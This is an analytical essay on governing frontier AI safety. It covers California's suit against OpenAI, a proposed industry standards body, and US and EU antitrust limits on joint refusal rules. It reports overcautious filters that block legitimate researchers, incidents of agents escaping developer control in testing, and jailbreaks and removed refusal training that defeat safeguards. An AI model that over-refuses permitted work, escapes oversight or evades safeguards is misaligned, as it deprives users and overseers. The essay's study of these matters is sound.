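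Ordinary consumer law can also apply when a firm breaks a promise. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, relying on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The suit claims in part that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

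The fines alone would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits and change its practices, which would matter far more than the fines.

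Suits over deception punish a firm for promising more than it does, so a firm can protect itself by promising less. SB 53 limits this by requiring developers to publish a framework, although they choose most of its contents. Legal pressure also favors stricter filters, because a company can break its framework by leaving a filter out but is unlikely to break it by making the filter too strict. Nothing in SB 53 would help a flu biologist whose question an overcautious company blocks.

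### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has been the main advocate of a stronger industry body. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, he asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) called the proposal self-serving but useful. It urged governments to accept the offer provided that civil society and governments take part and the resulting standards are enforceable, since an unenforced one would be "only a suggestion, not a standard". The paper cited international rules on money laundering, which countries follow to avoid being blacklisted, and on bank capital, which national regulators enforce.

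In a July essay, Hassabis proposed that an American organisation test the most powerful systems before their release. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory body, and his model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. He expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need expert staff and a great deal of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

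The three companies were already discussing the idea before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for the industry to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traced the talks to Hassabis's essay. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September.

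At first the companies wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese-language account of the same reporting, Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, and the plan for SAFA grew out of that instruction.

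As Li describes the plan, SAFA would have four jobs:

- It would support testing by third parties before a company releases a model.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would specify what companies must do to fulfil the voluntary safety commitments they have already made.
- It would certify independent auditors.

The third job would address the vague wording of the companies' frameworks. If SAFA defined phrases such as "appropriate safeguards", an auditor could find that a company had failed. None of the four jobs, as reported, includes checking how many honest requests a company's filters block.

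The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted to add tests to CAISI's. A second tester could catch what the first missed, but two bodies with different tests might reach different verdicts on the same model, and the one that the companies fund would have a reason to be lenient.

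SAFA's scope was just as unsettled. It would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, though a model that passed the threshold could come under the rules later. Membership is partly a question of legitimacy, but it also affects enforcement. In the example of the two firms, a rule that covers only one of them gives that firm the same reason to defect as before.

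SAFA's relation to the Forum, which the same three companies helped to launch, is also unclear. The Forum describes good practice, whereas SAFA would judge whether companies follow it. One person who had taken part in the Forum's work doubted that another organisation would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new body. The doubt is fair as long as SAFA's powers remain undefined. If SAFA gained real powers, it could handle public requirements while the Forum kept its confidential channel for warnings. If one body did both, firms might stop sharing frankly because they could be penalised for what they disclosed.

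### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation, which makes it an attractive model for companies that want to avoid a new government agency. But its power comes from federal law. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

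| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms that deal with the public | Terms undecided |
| Approval of rules | SEC, usually after public comment | No government oversight planned |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion, which closes a firm's public business | Not set out |
| Appeals | SEC, then the federal courts | Not set out |
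| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal |

Compulsory membership makes the penalties work. A brokerage cannot escape a fine by resigning, because it would lose the right to do business with the public. But an AI company that disliked SAFA's verdict could leave and go on selling the same model, and SAFA could do no more than say so publicly. In the two-firm example, a penalty of 1.5 keeps both filters in place only if neither firm can avoid it by giving up less than 1.

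FINRA's history shows that membership need not be compulsory from the start. Congress authorized such associations in 1938, but membership in FINRA's predecessor was formally voluntary until Congress made it compulsory in 1983. Staying outside was expensive, because the law let members refuse non-members the discounts they gave one another. SAFA would need a comparable advantage, which the companies can't easily create because competition law restricts what they may jointly deny to outsiders. Governments and insurers have more freedom. If federal agencies bought only models that a SAFA-certified auditor had passed, or insurers charged more to cover the others, companies would have a financial reason to stay.

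Oversight by the SEC also protects the firms that FINRA regulates. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought the Constitution likely forbids a private body to put a firm out of business without government review. SAFA would not exercise government power, so the ruling does not apply to it directly. But if a law later made SAFA's verdicts binding, Congress would probably have to give a government agency final authority over them. A small developer could then appeal when a body founded by its largest competitors ruled against it.

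### The position in December 2026

In early December 2026, SAFA was still a plan. Its target date had not yet passed, and no reliable source had reported a launch. A news aggregator claimed in October that the body had formally started, but this remains unconfirmed.

The founders were still looking for leaders in September. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both have the expertise, but METR assesses OpenAI's models and SAFA would certify assessors, so either appointment would need clear rules on conflicts of interest.

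Meanwhile, on 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed another set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. It commits the companies to controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. Amazon and Microsoft, both Forum members, did not sign. Baker Botts points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

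The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have held the board review. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but they fall before SAFA is likely to be certifying anyone. Each company will therefore choose its own auditor, and nobody has yet defined what the auditor must check.

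OpenAI's programme for outside assessors shows how much discretion that leaves. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors and linked the programme to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, the four get access to such things as unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems.

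In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said this was far less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI is right that no standards exist, but that supports SAFA more than it supports the programme. For now, the company being assessed decides what the assessors may see, and if it gives them less than it promised, they can only complain or leave.

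Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Democratic and one Republican member of the House, would place outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories by law, and OpenAI supports it. A legal right of access would stop companies from shutting evaluators out for reporting problems, but whether companies had to fix those problems would depend on what else Congress put in the bill.

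The executive branch may move sooner. On 4 October Trump set up a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, the task force is considering whether to make developers report incidents. Incident reporting is one of the four jobs planned for SAFA, but a federal requirement would apply to Meta and every other developer it covered, whether or not they had joined an industry body.

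## When a joint safety rule breaks competition law

A federal requirement would have a legal advantage over an industry rule. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, whereas competitors who agree to withhold a service may be, even if they do it to prevent an attack. American competition law leaves the Forum's members fairly free to warn each other of danger, but it is a serious obstacle to agreements on which requests to refuse, because courts give public safety very little weight as a reason for limiting competition.

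### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements between competitors are unlawful in themselves, or *per se*. They include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A court that puts an agreement in this category does not ask whether it did any harm or why the companies made it.

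Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm. The defendants can reply that the agreement helps competition, for instance by making possible a product that none of them could offer alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Because the test considers only effects on competition, preventing deaths would not by itself justify an agreement that harms competition.

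Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that courts sometimes apply the rule of reason even to limits on output. They may do so when they have little experience of the type of arrangement, or when the product could not exist without cooperation. Sports leagues are the usual example of the second case, because teams must agree on rules before they can play. An AI company can sell a chatbot without any agreement with its rivals, so it would have to rely on the court having little experience of such arrangements.

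The Justice Department and the FTC enforce Section 1, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private parties can sue too, and a private plaintiff who wins collects three times its loss. A promise by the federal agencies not to sue therefore only partly protects a company.

### Acting alike without an agreement

Section 1 applies only where there is an agreement. If OpenAI sees that Anthropic has tightened its filters and does the same for fear of looking careless, the two companies have not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused the regional phone companies of conspiring to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because each company could have had its own reasons for doing so and the customers had alleged no facts suggesting an agreement. By the same reasoning,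 the overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber refusals is lawful unless somebody can show that the companies agreed to it.

But courts can infer an agreement without a signed document. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on later showings of their films. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand and that the plan would work only if all joined.

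The Forum's unpublished guidance on dual-use requests has some of these features if it describes to six competitors how a model should respond and each knows that the others have it. One difference is that, as far as outsiders know, members are free to ignore it. A record showing that a member adopted part of the guidance and rejected the rest for its own reasons would help that member in court.

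### Engineers, dentists and steel pipe

The Supreme Court has considered several collective rules defended as protecting the public. The most discouraging precedent for the Forum is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from giving clients any price information that would let them compare bids, so a client learned the fee only after choosing an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work, making buildings and bridges dangerous.

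The Court held that the safety argument was inadmissible, though it did not dispute that bad engineering kills people. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and a defendant cannot use the rule of reason to reopen that decision. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that the Court called the defence a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. The Court added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute. It left some room for narrower rules, and told the society that it could ask the trial court for permission to adopt a guideline against deceptively low bids.

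The conduct in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) was closer to a joint refusal to answer questions. Dental insurers wanted patients' X-rays to check whether treatment had been necessary. The federation, a group of Indiana dentists, forbade its members to send them. In two parts of the state, where members were a heavy majority of local dentists, insurers could not get the X-rays for years. The federation said it was protecting patients, since an insurer who relied on X-rays alone might refuse to pay for care a patient needed.

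The Court declined to treat the rule as unlawful in itself, but the dentists still lost because they had agreed to withhold something customers wanted and could not point to any benefit to competition. The Court also rejected their argument about quality. In its view, they were claiming, as the engineers had, that customers would make dangerous choices if they had the information they asked for. It also found no evidence that insurers' use of the X-rays had harmed patients. The federation claimed that insurers who used X-rays in this way were breaking state law, but the Court answered that competitors may not collude to stop a practice just because it is unlawful.

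Safety standards fare better, provided the procedure for setting them is fair. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private association whose electrical code many states and cities adopted as law. The code approved steel pipes for carrying electrical wiring through buildings. A maker of plastic pipes proposed adding its product to the code, and a panel of the association supported the change. Steel producers then recruited 230 people to join the association and paid for them to attend its annual meeting, where they voted against the proposal. It failed by 394 votes to 390.

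A jury awarded the plastic pipe maker $3.8 million before trebling. Allied Tube, the largest steel producer, claimed the immunity that American law gives people who jointly petition a government. The Supreme Court refused it because the association was a private body whose voters included companies with money at stake. Justice Brennan wrote that courts tolerate private safety standards because they can help buyers, but only on the understanding that the standards rest on expert judgement and that the procedure stops interested members from biasing the result. The Court ruled against Allied Tube even though the steel producers had broken none of the association's rules.

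The ruling also leaves AI companies free to jointly ask Congress or an agency for a rule, including one that would restrict their own products, because that is real petitioning.

### Carmakers that agreed not to do better

The engineers and dentists said they were protecting the public from competition. In 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, dealt with companies whose cooperation had held safety back. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014 about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A larger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly or go longer between refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and ranges between refills, and shared their estimates of how much fluid the cars would use.

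The Commission concluded that each carmaker thereby knew its rivals would not clean beyond the legal minimum, although all of them had the technology to do so. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the others. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel purely for limiting technical development, with no price-fixing or division of customers. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as a standard filler neck for the tank, quality standards for the fluid and joint work on dosing software.

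The decision is a warning to the Forum about consensus lists. A list of safeguards that every member already has could raise standards by embarrassing companies that lag behind. But if members came to an understanding that refusal training and automated monitoring were enough, and that none of them would spend money on identity checks that give more biologists access, they would be doing roughly what the carmakers did. There is no evidence of such an understanding, and the wide differences between members' frameworks and models count against it.

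### Shelters in American and European law

Congress and the agencies have created several protections for useful cooperation, but most of them fit information exchange much better than they fit rules about refusals.

| Shelter | What it gives | Main gap for hazard rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act (1993) | Rule of reason for joint research; single damages if the parties notify the agencies | Excludes agreements that restrict what a party provides to customers | In force |
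| 2004 amendment for standards bodies | The same protection for the standards body | Does not cover the companies that take part | In force |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Full antitrust exemption for exchanging cyber threat information | Does not clearly reach biological or chemical misuse | Temporary; last extension that is clear ran to 30 September 2026 |
| Guidelines on competitor collaboration (2000) | The federal agencies' account of how they judge joint projects | Never bound courts, states or private plaintiffs | Agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and are working on a replacement |
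| Business review letter | The Justice Department's present intention on a specific plan | Does not stop a later change of mind or a private suit | Available |
| Article 101(3) of the EU treaty | Exempts agreements that meet four conditions | The companies must prove that they meet them | In force |

The research act would probably cover members that sign a contract to design a biological test together. Felstead notes that its protection applies to people making or performing a contract. That excludes much of what engineers do when they discover a problem, such as phoning a counterpart at another company.

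The protection for standards bodies also fits the Forum poorly. To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and a way to appeal, but the Forum's board consists of representatives of six suppliers. A recognised standards committee such as INCITS is much more likely to qualify, so setting a biological threshold there would be legally safer than setting it in a Forum brief. The companies that voted on it would still have to rely on ordinary competition law.

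The 2015 cybersecurity act offers the strongest protection, but its future is the least certain. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November and has since extended it through spending laws. A draft House bill on AI would have renewed it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), but there is no known renewal beyond September 2026. Exchanges made before a lapse keep their protection.

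Even when in force, the act covers only threats to computer systems and the information on them. It clearly covers reports of malware or of attempts to steal a model's files, but a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen does not obviously threaten a computer system. The act also expressly excludes boycotts and the exchange of customer lists from its protection.

A company can request a business review letter by describing its plan to the Justice Department, which replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. In 2000 the department used this procedure to clear a similar plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for power companies, to exchange information about cyber threats. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that reviews often take months, too slow for a vulnerability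 that attackers may already be using. But the agencies have some control over the speed. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they promised to answer public health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A company also needs only one letter for a standing arrangement, not one for every jailbreak.

In the EU, Article 101 of the treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and its third paragraph exempts those that pass four tests. An agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress. It must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. Companies judge for themselves whether they qualify and take the risk of being wrong.

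European competition authorities give more weight to public benefits than American courts do. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement in which washing machine makers, who together sold almost all the machines in Europe, promised to stop making the least energy-efficient models. It counted environmental benefits as well as savings on electricity bills. Its current guidelines are stricter and require that the people who benefit from a collective good substantially overlap with the customers the agreement harms. A rule that prevented a pandemic would easily meet that requirement, since it would protect chatbot users along with everyone else.

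### Sharing reports of safeguard failures

The Forum's exchange of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's filters, would very probably survive a challenge. Descriptions of these tricks contain no prices or sales plans, and a company that receives one can improve its own product. A court would apply the rule of reason, and the plaintiff would have trouble showing any harm to competition. Felstead also expects most forms of safety collaboration, including joint testing and the exchange of incident reports, to be lawful.

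Sharing safety reports can create competition risk when the reports contain commercially sensitive information. A warning about an unreleased model may reveal to rivals what a company is about to launch and when, and details about accounts that copy a model come close to customer information. Agreeing on how to respond carries more risk. If six companies each learn that a customer copies models and separately decide to close its accounts, they have acted in parallel, but if they agree to close them, a plaintiff could call it a boycott.

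The Forum's members seem to have stopped short of that line. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that they took a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. That caution is understandable for distillation, where the companies have an obvious commercial motive. It would be excessive for jailbreaks, and the 2025 agreement suggests that the members' lawyers eventually agreed.

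### Adopting a common biological threshold

A paper that describes "non-expert uplift" as common ground restricts nobody, because each member can still choose its own threshold and decide what follows from crossing it. The legal risk grows as members commit to more. If they promised each other to apply the threshold, a court would ask what that promise required them to do. A duty to run more tests costs money but leaves the product on sale, while a duty to hold back a model looks like an agreement to limit output.

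How the rule treated outsiders would also matter. The companies might agree that any model past the threshold must stay on its developer's servers, where filters can screen every request. This rule is defensible on safety grounds, since nobody can monitor a model that people have downloaded. But it would shut out competitors whose business is to give models away, much as the steel producers shut out plastic pipes. The Forum's members could answer that the rule rested on expert judgement, but they could not point to a procedure that kept interested companies from controlling the result.

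Under European guidelines, a standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and outsiders can get access to the standard on fair terms. The Forum's published threshold does well on compliance and access but badly on participation. If a standard fails one of these conditions, the companies have to defend its actual effects, but it is not unlawful for that reason alone.

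### Agreeing to refuse a class of questions

Suppose the six members sign a promise that none of their models will summarise research on how flu strains escape antibodies. The flu biologist then cannot get the answer from any of them. As in the dentists' case, customers want information that suppliers have jointly decided is too dangerous to hand over.

A plaintiff would first argue that the promise limits output and is therefore unlawful in itself. A court might hesitate to agree, because it would never have seen such an agreement and the Supreme Court declined to treat the dentists' agreement that way. Under the rule of reason, the companies could then argue that the biologist can still use xAI's models and the Chinese ones. If so, the agreement does little harm to competition, but it also does little to protect the public, because an attacker has the same alternatives. A more effective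 safety agreement would therefore make it easier for the plaintiff to show harm to competition.

The companies would also need a benefit that counts under the test. They might argue that one catastrophe would destroy public trust and shrink the market for everybody, but the engineers could have argued the same about collapsing bridges. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The scale is different, but people who drive over a bridge have rarely hired its designer either, and the Court did not accept the danger to them as a defence.

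Even if a court accepted the benefit, the plaintiff could point to less restrictive ways to achieve it. Each company could set its own filter, or the companies could offer trusted access, which would let the biologist get her answer after an identity check.

A narrower agreement would carry much less legal risk. If the members agreed only that no model would give instructions for making nerve agents, few honest customers would lose anything, and the attackers it blocked would be unlikely to sue. Each company would refuse such requests anyway, so the agreement would barely change what customers can buy. The legal risk and the burden on users therefore both rise with the number of legitimate questions that a joint rule blocks.

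Legality also depends on the form of the arrangement. Felstead examines four versions of a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for developers to pause work on dangerous models, and his conclusions carry over to refusals. A company that pauses on its own initiative breaks no law. A contract among competitors to pause together carries the most legal risk. An arrangement in which each company contracts separately with the same outside auditor, and pauses when the auditor tells it to, is somewhat easier to defend. However, one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A pause required by statute avoids the problem. SAFA could come to resemble the shared auditor if its founders promised to follow its verdicts.

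Commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a joint rule hold, but Felstead observes that they also prove to a court that an agreement exists. The two firms with costly filters each wanted assurance that the other would keep its filter. Under Section 1, a written assurance could be the plaintiff's strongest evidence.

In Europe the companies would have a better argument because of the washing machine decision. They would still have to prove that the joint refusal was indispensable, and the obvious objection is that companies that already fear blame would refuse on their own.

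### Proposals to change the law

In his 2025 paper, Felstead asked Congress to extend the research act to safety-related pauses, provided that the process was transparent, temporary and open to review. He also asked for an AI exemption modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity act, and endorsed a Law Reform Institute draft that would protect exchanges of information or assistance about the risks of frontier models. He asked the agencies to issue new collaboration guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research, and to encourage developers to request business review letters.

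The old guidelines had general safe harbours, which presumed that a joint project was lawful if the participants together held no more than 20% of the market or, for research, if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. Felstead concedes that neither would help the leading AI companies. Their market share is too large, so a new safe harbour would have to depend on what they do together.

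In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole asked only for clearer guidance on existing law, especially on distillation. In February, the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued in a submission that the agencies should ask whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation, not whether competitors coordinated in some formal sense.

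In July, two senators and two House members, from both parties, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Two people from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports the bill, wrote Just Security's account of it. The bill would protect companies that share information or help each other against listed risks, including weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber weapons, theft of models by China and three other states, and loss of control over AI. It would also protect agreements to delay developing or releasing a model, if the companies notified the Justice Department beforehand.

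The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop conduct that would otherwise break antitrust law, and a court could stop even good-faith cooperation that was likely to make the risk worse.

The word "exclusively" could cause trouble for the members' work against distillation, because that work protects both safety and profits. It is also unclear whether the bill covers joint refusals. Just Security describes it as covering information, assistance and delay, so a permanent agreement not to answer certain questions would fall outside it unless a court reads "assistance" broadly. Leaving out such agreements seems right, because a delay ends and the department hears about it in advance, whereas a joint refusal would have no end date and the biologist would get no notice of it.

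### The dispute over a waiver

Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, brought a specialists' question to the public. He wanted the leading companies to coordinate on slowing development, and wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported. Such a waiver would be very different from one that covered a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

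Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded on 15 September. Speaking for himself, and without naming Anthropic, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulation makes it harder for newcomers to enter the market, and an exemption would let the companies already there stop competing with each other. His position was consistent with his earlier praise for competition among model developers, which a coordinated slowdown would weaken. He had called that competition "pretty ferocious" a month before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

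Ferguson is right to be suspicious of a broad exemption. There is less reason to be suspicious of a rule that protects only exchanges of jailbreaks and is open to small developers, who can least afford lawyers and have no seat in the Forum.

OpenAI took a different position from Anthropic. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it with them. This contradicts Amodei less than it seems to, because Lehane was speaking about talks, which existing law probably allows, and his remark does not settle whether the companies could agree to slow down. OpenAI was also among the developers that had earlier asked the government to remove antitrust obstacles to security work.

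Several antitrust officials, past and present, likewise thought existing law sufficient. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the post under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's assessment by Miller, also found more room for joint work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some smaller competitors, including Cohere, also objected.

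These officials are probably right about sharing information. Their assurances are less useful for a pause or a joint refusal, because the agencies' 2014 cybersecurity statement, which Woodward alluded to, concerned technical information about threats. Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates.

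It is also hard to tell how much antitrust law deters the companies. The evidence that it does comes mostly from the companies, their association and off-the-record remarks about cautious lawyers. Even Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also hold back cooperation. A developer that wanted certainty could take up Woodward's offer or request a business review letter, but none has publicly announced doing so. The fear does have some basis, though. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow technological progress. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit shows that companies can be sued despite federal goodwill.

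The agencies had issued no guidance on AI safety by early December, although Mondaq reported that the Justice Department was considering it. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection or fits within existing law.

Congress had not resolved the matter either. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. On 1 December, lawmakers were still arguing over the final version's contents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the July proposal does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats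 will control. One of them, the Democrat George Whitesides, now co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety.

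## Whether wider participation makes the rules legitimate

Under competition law, an agreement generally becomes harder to defend as more of the market joins it. Supporters of common hazard policies see each new participant as a gain, because attackers then have fewer places to go and because a rule that many parties accept is less likely to be one company's opinion. The first reason concerns output legitimacy, or whether the rules work, and it mostly holds, though it depends on which company joins. The second concerns input legitimacy, or whether the people affected have a say. Adding companies does much less for input legitimacy, because most of the people affected by the refusals do not work for any of them.

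### What each additional company is worth

An attacker needs only one model that will help, so if several models are equally capable, the public is about as safe as the least strict provider allows. As a hypothetical example, suppose that five companies sell equally capable models, that a strict filter stops all misuse of the model it protects, and that attackers pick models at random. The table gives the chance that an attacker gets help.

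| Companies with the filter | Attacker tries one model | Attacker tries two | Attacker tries all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If attackers choose at random among five models, each filter lowers the chance of success by 20 points for an attacker who gives up after one refusal. An attacker who tries two models fails only if both have filters, so the second filter lowers the chance by 10 points and the fifth by 40. The first four filters don't reduce the chances of an attacker who tries every model.

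The people most likely to build a weapon are persistent, so the last column is closest to the hazards that concern the Forum. It also shows why a holdout has so much bargaining power. In that column, the rule gives complete protection if the fifth company joins and none if it doesn't. While it stays out, the fifth company gains the customers the others turn away, so it can ask for a weaker rule as a condition of joining.

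Real filters sometimes fail, so wide participation is less reassuring than the table suggests. If each filter lets one attacker in twenty through, and the filters fail independently, a person who tries all five models succeeds about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 5% if only one company were in the market. Companies can reduce these failures by telling each other about jailbreaks, so a common rule does more good when its members also share this information.

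### An unrestricted model a few months behind

Developers outside the five companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a filter on a company's servers has no effect on a copy running elsewhere. The developer's own refusal training gives little protection either. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of it from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused more protein-design requests than any other model Weidener and colleagues tested, but someone who downloads it can train those refusals away.

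How much the five filters achieve then depends on how far the best open-weight model trails the leading models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the lag had averaged about three months since 2023. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months. Both estimates predate Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose release in July 2026 alarmed officials in Washington. In *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Transformer judged that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models but suggested that China might be catching up.

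Suppose the five companies' models all become able, on 1 January, to give a novice serious help with some attack, and all five filters work perfectly. If unrestricted, downloadable models lag three to eight months behind, one will offer the same help sometime between 1 April and 1 September. After that, the filters stop only people who can't or won't use the downloadable model. The joint rule therefore delays access to this help by three to eight months, and it causes a similar delay for each new dangerous ability.

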